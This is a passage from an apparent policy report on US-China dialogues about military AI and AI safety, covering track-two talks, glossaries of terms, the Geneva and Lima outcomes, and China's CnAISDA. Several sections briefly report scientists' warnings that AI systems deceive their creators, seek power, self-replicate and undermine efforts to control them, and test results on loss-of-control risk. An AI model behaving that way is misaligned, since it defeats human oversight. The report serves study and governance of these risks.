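| 4 and 5 | Between October 2020 and April 2022 | Not established | Not established |
| 6 | 7 April 2022 | Video | Common terms and confidence-building measures |
| 7 | Between April 2022 and September 2023 | Not established | Not established |
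| 8 | 29 September 2023 | Milan | Terms and military scenarios |
| 9 | 18 February 2024 | Munich | The first six glossary terms |
| 10 | 16–17 June 2024 | Bali | Terms, AI companies, the government talks and a crisis simulation |
| 11 | 7 October 2024 | Venice | Catastrophic risks, disinformation and future work |

Politics disrupted the dialogue more than the pandemic did. Xiao said that new American sanctions made the conversations harder, and she and her CISS colleague Zhu Rongsheng wrote in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that the discussions had progressed "haltingly". Official contacts fared worse. Former American diplomat Jay Kimmel recalls in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that China suspended several military and law enforcement dialogues after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. The experts' dialogue survived that break. Hass, who has followed it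 from the start, said in 2026 that some meetings seemed to achieve nothing but were followed by sudden progress.

### What the experts agreed on military AI

The first public account came in December 2020, 14 months after the dialogue began. Fu and Allen (2020), in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, each contributed an essay. Allen listed the four questions that the teams had discussed:

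- whether some targets or places should be off limits to weapons that use AI
- how human oversight and the principle of proportionality could prevent a conflict from escalating by accident
- whether to restrict the data used to train such weapons, and whether to ban attacks that corrupt an opponent's data
- what the two countries should do to build international rules

Fu opposed a complete ban on weapons that select and kill people by themselves, an idea popular among campaigners. She expected no early agreement on a ban and thought that armies would adopt AI in any case. She argued that it was more practical to hold the new weapons to existing law. On the technical side, she worried that an attacker might be unable to limit the damage from a strike, and that an enemy might tamper with training data, leading commanders to deploy troops based on false reconnaissance. She also worried that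 machines lack the common sense that helps people recognise an absurd recommendation.

The two teams agreed on the main points. Both said that AI weapons should comply with international law, particularly the rule of distinction, which forbids attacks on civilians, and the rule of proportionality, which forbids civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. The weapons should operate under "appropriate human oversight or control". The teams also wanted more research into AI whose decisions people can understand, better testing, and further talks.

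Much of this was easy to accept because "appropriate" leaves open how much oversight a weapon needs. The Chinese team tried to be more exact by proposing to sort weapons into five levels, from semi-automated to fully automated, so that rules could become stricter as the human role shrank. Allen's essay does not mention the scheme. Fu also called for banning decision-support systems that do not account for responsibility or risk, but Allen's list of shared conclusions contains nothing similar. Neither author reported agreement about who should decide to use nuclear weapons.

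### Exercises without flags

Schneider, who directs Hoover's programme on war games, wrote many of the scenarios that the teams used to move beyond prepared statements. The early ones were simple hypotheticals. Later, when the teams met in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same side and tried to contain a crisis after an AI system made a mistake in a conventional war. Schneider made sure players could not tell which country was which. Because either government might have caused the accident, nobody had to defend their own.

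The subjects ranged from accidental attacks by AI-enabled weapons to disinformation, and even the first attempt touched on AI and the use of nuclear weapons. Schneider had wondered whether the group was ready for that and found it was. In Milan the experts discussed swarms combining different kinds of drones, large language models (the technology behind chatbots), and how commanders could avoid relying too heavily on an algorithm. In Bali, Schneider ran a full crisis simulation, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Organizes the Tenth Round of U.S.-China Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

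The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider found the choices informative because they showed what each team feared most. Lu Chuanying, who played on the Chinese side, came away thinking that AI would give commanders better information faster but also create uncertainty that could lead to escalation. He remembered almost everyone insisting on keeping a human in the loop.

The exercises are a limited guide to a real crisis. The players were scholars and retired officers who commanded no forces and had no leader waiting for an answer, and the organisers chose accidents that both countries would want to contain. A deliberate attack disguised as an accident would be a harder test. But the exercises show that Chinese participants with military backgrounds were willing to discuss nuclear escalation with Americans, a subject on which their government was reluctant to negotiate.

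### Two glossaries

Participants found early on that they used the same words in different senses, so they set up a working group on terminology. It first met by video on 10 August 2023, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Holds the First Meeting of the Terminology Working Group* (2023). CISS had proposed 64 terms and Brookings 42, and 25 appeared on both lists. Xiao saw an encouraging precedent in the joint glossary of nuclear terms that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, all nuclear powers, had published in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussion.

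The group first planned a joint US-China glossary and discussed principles for it in September 2023, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Holds the 2nd Meeting of the Terminology Working Group* (2023). In 2024, however, two separate documents appeared, one written by each side. *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use* (Xu, 2025), in the newspaper *China Daily*, nevertheless described a "shared glossary". Hass and Kahl presented the parallel format as a deliberate choice, since a definition vague enough for both sides to accept would hide the differences that the experts wanted to understand. That is a good argument for separate documents, but it does not explain why the original plan changed.

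The most important difference concerns autonomous weapons. In the Brookings Institution's *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), the American experts used the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This definition includes weapons that an operator can override. In Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), the Chinese experts relied on a paper China submitted to the United Nations in 2022, which divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has at least five features: it is lethal, no human intervenes at any point in its mission, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills regardless of circumstances, and it learns in ways people cannot predict.

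A drone that finds and attacks tanks by itself but has an abort button is an autonomous weapon under the American definition, but it is not "unacceptable" under the Chinese one, because somebody can stop it. The Chinese experts would prohibit unacceptable weapons and regulate the rest. But few armies would want a weapon with all five features that the Chinese definition requires, so such a ban would restrict very little. An American who heard a Chinese colleague support a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons could easily mistake this for a much larger concession.

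The two teams defined "meaningful human control" differently. The American definition, taken from a paper by two American scholars, requires operators to make informed decisions, know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and have training on a weapon that engineers have designed and tested for effective control. The Chinese team pointed out that the phrase is not an official military term, and interpreted it to mean that a human must confirm the action at critical points, such as when the system verifies a target and before it strikes. A commander who understood a well-tested missile and launched it at a distant area, where it would choose a target on arrival, might satisfy the American definition, but the Chinese one seems to require another confirmation before impact.

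The Americans define transparency as how much information people can get about an AI system. The Chinese definition also requires that people be able to understand how the system works, but adds the condition that transparency must not harm "national interests". Any agreement to be transparent about military AI would immediately be subject to that exception.

Dong Ting, the CISS fellow who joined the dialogue through this group, described the work as mapping where and why the two sides perceive risk differently. The glossaries do this well for the terms they cover. Both teams wrote that the definitions were provisional, but an official preparing for talks could use them to spot a misunderstanding before it reached a joint text.

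The teams also disagreed about how far the technology might go. Hass had the impression that the Chinese were more sceptical about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that equals or surpasses human abilities in every area. In January 2025 Lu, speaking for himself, doubted that existing methods would lead to AGI. Xiao replied that opinion in China was divided and that some scientists strongly expected it. Schneider thought the argument was partly irrelevant. She said that what matters for war and peace is when leaders believe a system is intelligent enough to make major decisions, because they may then hand those decisions over to it.

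### Advice to the two governments

On 15 November 2023 Biden and Xi met at an estate in Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments should talk about AI. Rumours of a more concrete deal had circulated before the summit, according to CNAS's *A Blueprint for a Functional China-US Working Group on AI* (2024). The agreement gave the experts an audience for their advice, which they soon began to offer.

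In *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, published by the Brookings Institution in January 2024, Hass and Graham Webster urged the governments to choose a few concrete problems. They warned that the new channel might otherwise become a forum for the "ritual airing of grievances". In April, Hass and Kahl drew on experience from the track-two dialogue to suggest an agenda.

They put military AI first, proposing that officials discuss how human oversight could prevent unintended escalation and look for confidence-building measures. They then turned to dangers both countries face, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks on hospitals, dams, power grids and air traffic control, or the release of a dangerous pathogen. They also asked how a government could find out who was behind a fake video of its leaders, and which channel it should use to ask the other side about it. They thought the two countries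 should agree early on rules for AI-generated media in politics, which they had failed to do for cybersecurity. They added that Washington would have to work with its allies in parallel.

This was sensible advice, but the broad agenda was hard to reconcile with the January call for a few narrow topics. Starting with military AI was also risky. Xiao and Zhu, writing the same month, thought the lack of trust made agreement more feasible on social questions than on military security. When the two governments met, they discussed AI risk in general terms, without their defence ministries, rather than starting with either military or social questions.

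### The Geneva talks

The meeting took place on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, which also included the Commerce Department, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024). Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led a Chinese team of civilian officials from the state and the Party.

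Both governments called the talks constructive, but their accounts emphasised different points. The Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". According to the Chinese account, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's readout*, Beijing protested at American restrictions on its AI industry and wanted the United Nations to take the lead in governing the technology. The talks produced no joint statement or concrete decision, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). Each side aired its grievances, much as Webster and Hass had feared.

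Hass later blamed poor preparation, telling Brookings in July 2026 that the Geneva meeting had been "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda and what they might achieve. His account is supported by a report from CNAS, a Washington think tank, which said less than three weeks before the meeting that the governments had made little progress in defining their working group.

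The delegations were also poorly matched. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts, while a diplomat responsible for relations with a whole region led the Chinese team. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) conclude that both sides should send senior officials and real technical experts.

A month after the official talks in Geneva, the Brookings and CISS teams discussed them at a meeting in Bali. Sun Chenghao, Liu Chong and Sellitto gave the opening speeches. The participants concluded that the governments should focus on shared concerns and add technical exchanges, and offered to supply background knowledge. Because a scholar from CICIR spoke in the session, this advice could have reached Chinese officials fairly directly, although there is no public evidence that anyone used it.

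After Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, met Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, in Beijing on 27 and 28 August, the Chinese side indicated that there would be a second official round of talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. The round did not take place before Biden left office in January 2025, and neither government has explained why. The American election was ten weeks away when Wang and Sullivan met, which left little time and gave Beijing a reason to wait for the winner.

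Better preparation would have solved only part of the problem. China wanted to discuss export controls on advanced chips, but the United States regarded them as a national security matter and would not negotiate over them. An agreed agenda could have kept this dispute out of the talks, but China would still have suspected that the United States was discussing AI safety while trying to hold back Chinese AI.

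### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents on 16 November 2024, in Lima. They "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) uses identical wording apart from the opening verb, so officials had almost certainly negotiated the sentence beforehand.

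The surrounding text differs more between the two versions. In the American version, the leaders also stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese version leaves this out, along with an American phrase about improving AI safety. Beijing may have just shortened its account, or it may have been willing to publish a commitment on nuclear decisions but nothing wider on military AI.

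Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). He saw a risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in this field, though he did not think anyone had been about to hand nuclear weapons over to a machine. He described the statement as a basic principle to build on, but he had no assurance that the Trump administration would keep to it.

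The commitment covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it does not stop either country from using AI to detect an incoming attack, analyse intelligence or recommend a response. A president could remain formally in control while relying on a machine's warning that he had no time to check. The leaders did not agree on inspections or a definition of "human control", even though their experts had just published two glossaries that explain control differently. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and suggests identifying the particular risks at each step of a nuclear decision.

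### Did the unofficial talks prepare the statement?

Members of the dialogue have linked it to the principle the two presidents endorsed in Lima, that humans should keep control of nuclear launches. Kahl told the audience in January 2025 that his teams had agreed on this aim and were proud the presidents had endorsed it. Forrest went further and traced the progress to the glossary. The link to the glossary is weak, because neither of the 2024 glossaries has an entry on nuclear weapons or nuclear command.

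The timing gives the broader claim some support, because Hass and Kahl published the experts' understanding in April 2024, seven months before the presidents met in Lima. They wrote that humans must "maintain control over and be responsible for the final decision to use nuclear weapons". The presidents used several of the same words but left out "final" and the reference to responsibility, so American officials did not copy the sentence verbatim, if they copied it at all.

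It is also unclear when the experts reached their understanding. The essays of December 2020 do not mention it, and the earliest clear public evidence of it comes from the American side. The interim report that CISS published in April 2024, the same month as Hass and Kahl's paper, does not mention nuclear weapons. The Chinese team may have agreed in private and preferred not to publicize it at home, or the point may have seemed more important to the Americans.

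Other people had the same idea at the time. In February 2024 Matt Sheehan, who was not speaking for this dialogue, suggested a commitment to human control of nuclear weapons as an opening gesture. "It's not a huge sacrifice, but is meaningful symbolism," he said in Axios' *What U.S.–China cooperation on AI could look like* (2024). Experts from the two countries also met elsewhere, including at the talks in Thailand that DefenseScoop covered. So even if Chinese officials first heard the proposal from scholars, they may not have heard it from those in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue.

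American officials did not need the dialogue to give them the idea of human control over nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions on nuclear use. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* points out that a White House memorandum repeated the rule for AI in October 2024, a month before Lima. Washington was therefore asking China to match a policy that the United States had already adopted. It is less clear why Beijing agreed, and why it did so in November 2024.

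The experts' understanding was not enough on its own to change Beijing's position. It had been public for months when China refused to sign a declaration in Seoul that ruled out AI control of nuclear launches. In Lima, a reporter reminded Sullivan of that recent refusal and asked what had changed. Sullivan said he could not speak for China's decision-making. When pressed, he said only that there had been no such agreement at Woodside and now there was one. He did not mention unofficial talks.

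China may have disliked something else in the Seoul text, or preferred to make the promise directly to the United States. A summit between the two presidents offered advantages that a conference declaration could not. Both leaders needed a result, and this one required them to give up almost nothing. Biden was about to leave office and wanted to secure the progress he had made with Xi, as The Public's Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* reported. Xi could present China as responsible shortly before a less predictable president took over in Washington.

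Government channels could also have carried the idea. The White House readout describes the AI commitments as "building on" the official dialogue and on each country's support for the other's AI resolution at the United Nations. AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* also connects the Geneva talks with a later agreement. If government channels did carry the idea, the talks achieved more than their reputation suggests, perhaps by giving officials on both sides a subject to pursue afterwards.

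Kimmel, the former diplomat, writes that the two governments launched a working group on nuclear command and control in 2024, which may have been a more direct source of the sentence. Officials in such a group would have been the natural people to draft it. But Kimmel gives no names or meeting dates, and GZERO Media wrote that China had resisted nuclear arms talks for months before the summit. Without knowing when the group met, we cannot say how much it contributed.

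There is also little evidence of people moving between the dialogue and government. Kahl joined the dialogue after leaving the Pentagon, so he could not have brought its conclusions to his job there, though he could have discussed them with former colleagues. On the Chinese side, the conclusions may have reached officials through Liu Chong, who held a position at CICIR, or through the unnamed members of the team. The two institutions' published accounts identify no participant who later joined a government and worked on the Lima text.

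Chinese participants have been more cautious than the Americans about claiming credit. When asked in January 2025 how the dialogue had performed, Xiao cited mutual understanding among the experts but admitted that political tension had limited its progress. She did not credit the dialogue with the Lima statement. Sun wrote in China-US Focus in early 2024 that track-two talks had laid an important foundation for the government dialogue, but in his 2026 account of Geneva and Lima he did not credit them with either. These omissions are weak evidence that the talks had no influence, because a Chinese scholar has good reason not to suggest that the president's words came from a meeting with Americans.

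By the spring of 2024, the dialogue had shown that Chinese specialists, some with military or intelligence connections, could accept the principle in front of Americans. Anyone in Beijing who read their reports would have known that the American request contained no obvious trap. This could have made agreement easier once the leaders wanted it. The dialogue is less likely to have been the source of the idea or the reason for the timing. Confirming even this smaller role would require the drafts exchanged before Lima, an internal report on the talks, or testimony from the staff of Sullivan or Wang Yi.

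## 2023 to 2025: AI scientists build bodies to represent China on safety

The Chinese experts in the Brookings dialogue mostly studied foreign policy, law or war. In 2023, governments began asking questions that required expertise in computer science, such as whether a chatbot could help a novice launch a cyberattack. Britain and the United States set up public institutes to study these questions. China had scientists who worried about the same dangers, but no institution that could represent it when the new institutes met.

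By February 2025, China had the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe how a small group with good contacts in government and abroad created it. Their Carnegie Endowment study, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, draws on dozens of interviews.

### Why China had no safety institute

Some Chinese scientists have worried about catastrophic risks from AI since at least the late 2010s. The concern became part of government policy in 2021, when the Ministry of Science and Technology said in a set of ethical norms that AI must always stay under human control. But the binding rules of the next two years dealt mainly with recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and politically sensitive chatbot output. By mid-2023 the leadership also wanted economic growth after the pandemic lockdowns, and the final rules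 on generative AI gave development and safety equal weight.

Chinese researchers were publishing more on how to keep AI systems aligned with human intentions. In May 2023 several leading Chinese academics signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Despite objections, Britain invited China to the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park that November. A vice minister of science and technology led a delegation of academics, and China signed the summit's declaration, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025). Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes during the summit. Other governments followed, and a year later an international network of institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco,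 with nine countries and the European Union as members.

China did not belong to the network, although a few Chinese experts joined some of the sessions. DigiChina could not establish why China was not a member. Beijing may have been slow to found an institute, the organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials may have feared that they would found one and not be invited. Without an institute, China had no formal place in the network's joint tests of AI models.

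### The scientists' own dialogues

Chinese scientists already had a forum with Western colleagues, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). It first met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, on 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley summit. The conveners were Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu who now heads a Tsinghua institute. An organisation called the Safe AI Forum hosted later meetings with local partners, according to the IDAIS website.

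The Oxford participants wrote that only coordinated action on research and governance could prevent uncontrolled development of the most advanced AI from posing unacceptable risks to humanity. They called for red lines, mandatory registration of models above a certain capability level, and a third of AI research budgets to go to safety.

The second meeting, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, produced a list of red lines. The signatories wanted to prohibit the development of AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without human involvement, seek power, or deceive their creators. They also wanted to ban systems that help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. On the second day they presented the list to senior Chinese officials and company heads. IDAIS reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm" but does not name them, and the organisers had an incentive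 to describe the reception warmly.

Several people from Chinese companies signed the Beijing statement, including Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance. Two months later, at the next AI summit, in Seoul, Zhipu was the only Chinese company to promise a safety framework with explicit risk thresholds. The Beijing meeting may have encouraged Zhang to make that promise, or he may have signed both texts because he already agreed with them.

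In Venice, from 5 to 8 September 2024, the scientists called AI safety a "global public good" and asked governments to keep it open to cooperation despite their other disputes. They had three more specific requests:

- international agreements and authorities that could prepare for an AI emergency
- frameworks under which developers would have to give assurances that their advanced systems are safe
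- more money for safety research, including ways to verify what a company or a government says about its systems

The fourth meeting, held in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, concentrated on deception by AI systems. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton took part. The signatories wrote that some AI systems were already able and inclined to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. They asked governments to require safety tests before release and monitoring before and after it. They also wanted red lines that outsiders could verify, an international body to coordinate standards, and research into systems that are safe by design. Afterwards they again met senior Chinese officials and company executives.

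In the Beijing statement of March 2024, the scientists said that nobody should develop a system that could deceive its creators, but in the Shanghai statement 16 months later they reported similar behaviour in systems already in use. Developers had therefore reached one of the red lines, or come very close to it, without any government stopping them. Verifying compliance is also difficult. The Venice signatories asked for research on verification, presumably because existing methods could not show whether a developer in another country was keeping its promises.

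### Signed statements and closed talks

The scientists wrote about what AI systems should never be able to do, while the security experts in the Brookings dialogue discussed how armed forces might use them. The scientists also published signed conclusions in English and Chinese, whereas the Brookings and CISS teams at first kept theirs confidential.

Chinese scholars who sign a statement commit themselves publicly, at home and abroad, so a signature is stronger evidence of their views than a remark at a private dinner. But a consensus statement leaves out whatever the signatories could not agree on, and people who doubt the danger are unlikely to attend the meetings. Hass, for example, thought his Chinese counterparts were more sceptical about AGI than the Americans. Someone who read only the scientists' statements would probably think Chinese experts are more alarmed than they are.

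Like the Brookings and CISS teams, the scientists talked behind closed doors and took their conclusions to officials. The two efforts also shared some people and money. Fu Ying and Xue Lan signed the scientists' Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements. The Berggruen Institute, one of the two foundations behind the Brookings dialogue, helped to host the scientists in Venice, where the Brookings and CISS teams met a month later. An important difference was that Chinese AI companies attended the scientists' meetings, while the published list of the CISS team includes none.

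Regular contact with willing counterparts may also make people too hopeful about talks between governments. Kimmel asked former American negotiators and participants in unofficial AI safety talks to rate 12 possible topics for such talks. The former negotiators thought meaningful progress was more likely than not on only two: nuclear risk, and the use of new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software. The participants in the unofficial talks, who know the technology better but have seen fewer agreements fail, were more optimistic on nearly every topic.

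### How CnAISDA came about

A Chinese AI safety institute became a real possibility in June 2024, at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised the idea on a panel, and several of the Chinese speakers liked it. In July the Communist Party's leadership set a goal of creating an "AI safety supervision and regulation system". The leadership did not specify which risks the system would address, but mentioned the system alongside public safety problems such as pandemics.

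Several groups then competed to represent China on AI safety. Singer and colleagues found that new institutions opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and that websites appeared claiming to represent a Chinese institute. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June. In September he showed a slide at the United Nations with a name almost identical to the one the government eventually backed. There was no official announcement for months.

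CnAISDA finally launched on 11 February 2025, at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Xue chaired the event and presented the association as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute, which would represent China in dealings with other such institutes, according to I-AIIG's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). Yao and Tegmark spoke, and staff from Brookings and the Carnegie Endowment took part. The association's website had been online since at least 6 February.

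CnAISDA was founded in February, although some accounts give a later date. I-AIIG reported the launch the day after it happened and repeated the February date in 2026. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by an American research institute that warns about advanced AI, gives June 2025. This may be a confusion with the publication date of the Carnegie study it cites, which came out on 16 June 2025.

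The association's Chinese name translates as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", but its English name is "China AI Safety and Development Association". The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, including national security. Singer and colleagues suspect that the English name puts safety first to emphasize it to foreigners, while the Chinese name puts development first for a domestic audience.

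### Eight members and no staff

CnAISDA is a coalition of eight existing institutions.

| Member | What it does |
|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | Supplies the association's address and telephone number; employs Yao and Xue |
| Peking University | Has a research group on aligning AI with human intentions |
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Employs Zeng Yi |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Brings together the capital's AI researchers and tests models |
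| Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory | State-backed laboratory that tests models for dangerous abilities |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Research institute with Yao as dean |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Institute under the industry ministry that runs regular safety tests |
| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | Body under the same ministry that supports industry associations |

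CCID is the surprising member, with little connection to AI and some work for the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support or represent developers' interests among so many safety specialists.

The website lists ten experts but no director. Yao is the best known and among the most outspoken. He told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that people had found a way to create a new species far more powerful than themselves and would certainly be "eliminated" if they did nothing. President Xi has praised Yao's scientific work in a public letter. Xue has experience making policy, and Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai laboratory, has experience building and testing models.

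Fu Ying is not on the list, although she has been the association's main public voice. In the week of the launch, she wrote in the *South China Morning Post* that the association was China's counterpart to the foreign institutes. She also argued that open-source AI is safer than the closed systems of leading Western companies because outsiders can find its faults. Bengio disagrees because anyone can misuse a powerful model once its developer has published it. Fu's argument is also hard to reconcile with the association's founding document, which called for the ability to stop dangerous models from spreading, because a company cannot take back a model that people have downloaded.

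The document's six proposals would make the United Nations the centre of consultation on AI and have national safety institutes discuss common risks and exchange good practice. CnAISDA also wanted scientists and governments to agree on red lines and on warning thresholds for systems that might threaten human existence. France and India had set up their own institutes a month earlier without mentioning that advanced AI might be hard to control, so on this point the Chinese body was closer to the original British model.

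CnAISDA's daily work is very different from that of the British and American institutes. The British institute began with about £50 million a year and more than 100 staff, and it tests companies' models for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The American one, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, also tests models. In October 2025 CnAISDA still had no staff or budget of its own, and its website existed only in English, according to *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, by the same three researchers in AI Frontiers.

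A network had a political advantage because the government did not have to favor one rival institution over the others and could decide later who should regulate the most advanced models. Canada and France chose similar structures.

It is less clear which part of the Chinese state backs the association. Fu said only that it had government support, which an official of the planning commission later confirmed publicly. The commission may therefore be the backer, but two of the association's members answer to the industry ministry, and the association itself does not appear to be a government office.

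### What CnAISDA has done since its launch

CnAISDA made its first large appearance in China at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, where it held panels on subjects such as technical verification methods and the risks of AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. It also reissued a set of company promises. Seventeen Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, had signed the first version in December 2024 through an industry alliance linked to CAICT. The new version put slightly more weight on extreme risks and international cooperation, but DeepSeek did not sign it. AI Frontiers noted that none of the Chinese companies that made similar promises at the Seoul summit had kept them by then, and that many foreign companies had not either.

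On 18 July 2026, the association organised a closed meeting in Shanghai on AI safety and critical infrastructure. CISS and I-AIIG were among the co-hosts. More than 70 people came, including conference delegates from the United States and Britain and science officials from foreign embassies, according to I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). Yao named three kinds of risk: misuse, loss of control over systems that work on their own for long periods, and the erosion of people's ability to think. He and other speakers then presented tests and standards that their institutions had developed.

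So far, the members have done the testing. CAICT launched a safety benchmark in April 2024, and ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* lists new tests for programming models and AI smartphones, among other products. The Shanghai laboratory has done more on extreme risks. In July 2025 it published a framework for managing them and used software from the British institute to test Chinese and foreign models against it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, remarked that the risks and methods closely resembled those in British and American studies.

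American policy has limited what CnAISDA can do with the United States. In March 2025, a month after the Paris launch, the US government put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with the academy or transferring technology to it. The listing does not forbid conversation, but it is unclear when a conversation about AI counts as a transfer of technology, so cautious Americans may stay away.

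Contact has continued through private bodies. I-AIIG (2026) reported that in March 2026, Safe AI Forum staff met experts from CnAISDA and CAICT at Tsinghua and presented research on how countries could verify an agreement on extreme AI risks. CnAISDA has no known role in that year's government talks, led by Bessent and He Lifeng, although safety institutes could run the AI incident channel.

### Zeng Yi's institute and research network

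The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance opened in September 2024 under Zeng Yi. It is a city institute rather than a central government one, and Beijing's Bureau of Economy and Information Technology supervises it, according to the Chao Liu Lab at Beijing Normal University. The institute studies long-term risks, appears to test Chinese models for safety, and is tasked with amplifying "China's voice" in the field. It did not become a member of CnAISDA, but Zeng joined the association as an expert.

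Zeng has warned foreign audiences about AI more bluntly than most Chinese scholars have. He told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction in the short term as well as the long term. He also signed an open letter demanding a pause in large AI experiments. He said on Senator Sanders's panel in April 2026 that nobody had a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe.

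In October 2025 he started a research network, AIR Net, at a science conference in Beijing. His co-chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University, whom the World Internet Conference (2025) lists as co-director of a China-UK research centre on AI ethics. The network belongs to an alliance of scientific organisations connected with China's Belt and Road programme. Its members come from countries such as Brazil, Russia, Germany and the United Arab Emirates, and no American university is listed among them.

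Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh opened the network with a joint statement, AIR Net's *The Role and Mission of Researchers in AI Development and Governance* (2025). It describes researchers' duties to warn of risks, advise on policy and listen to the public, but contains no red lines. The network gives Zeng an audience in developing countries, which Beijing wants to win over, but is of little direct use for talks with Washington. Xue sits on its advisory board, and several CnAISDA experts are members.

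### Concordia AI as interpreter

Concordia AI has no seat in CnAISDA, but foreigners often learn about Chinese safety work from its reports. Brian Tse founded the organisation and runs it from Beijing. Kwan Yee Ng, who works there, calls it a social enterprise in *AI Policy in China*. Such bodies are often companies with a public purpose, so Concordia AI may not need the official sponsor that non-profit think tanks must have. The label does not show who funds its work, which readers would want to know because the organisation explains each side to the other.

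Concordia AI's best-known publication is a report on the state of AI safety in China. Tse handed out the first edition at the Bletchley summit in 2023, and Concordia AI later briefed more than a dozen organisations on it, including Brookings and Google DeepMind. The 2026 edition came out in July. The organisation also surveys the unofficial talks and counts 12 series between China and the West. Within a week of the Trump-Xi summit in May 2026, its newsletter summarised in English what scholars at CISS, Fudan University and CICIR had written about AI cooperation.

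Concordia AI also tests models. It worked with the Shanghai laboratory on the risk framework of July 2025 and runs its own platform for tracking the risks of leading models. The platform's May 2026 results showed that protection against misuse was improving but safety against loss of control was not. By August several models had crossed a key risk threshold, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Such findings are unwelcome to developers in any country, and their publication suggests that Concordia AI has some freedom to report bad news, at least about technology.

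### Is CnAISDA a shop window?

There is a good case that CnAISDA exists mainly to impress foreigners. It debuted in Paris, published its website in English and had no staff for domestic work. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it largely because China wanted to take part in international discussions. Practice inside China also seems to have changed little. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that the leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as compliance with rules, and that the authorities still concentrate on information security and online content.

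The association's members have influence in Beijing regardless of what the association does. Xue advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and chairs the national expert committee on AI governance, to which Zeng also belongs. CAICT helps lead the alliance through which Chinese companies made their safety promises. If the government had wanted only a display for visitors, it could have chosen people with less access to its officials.

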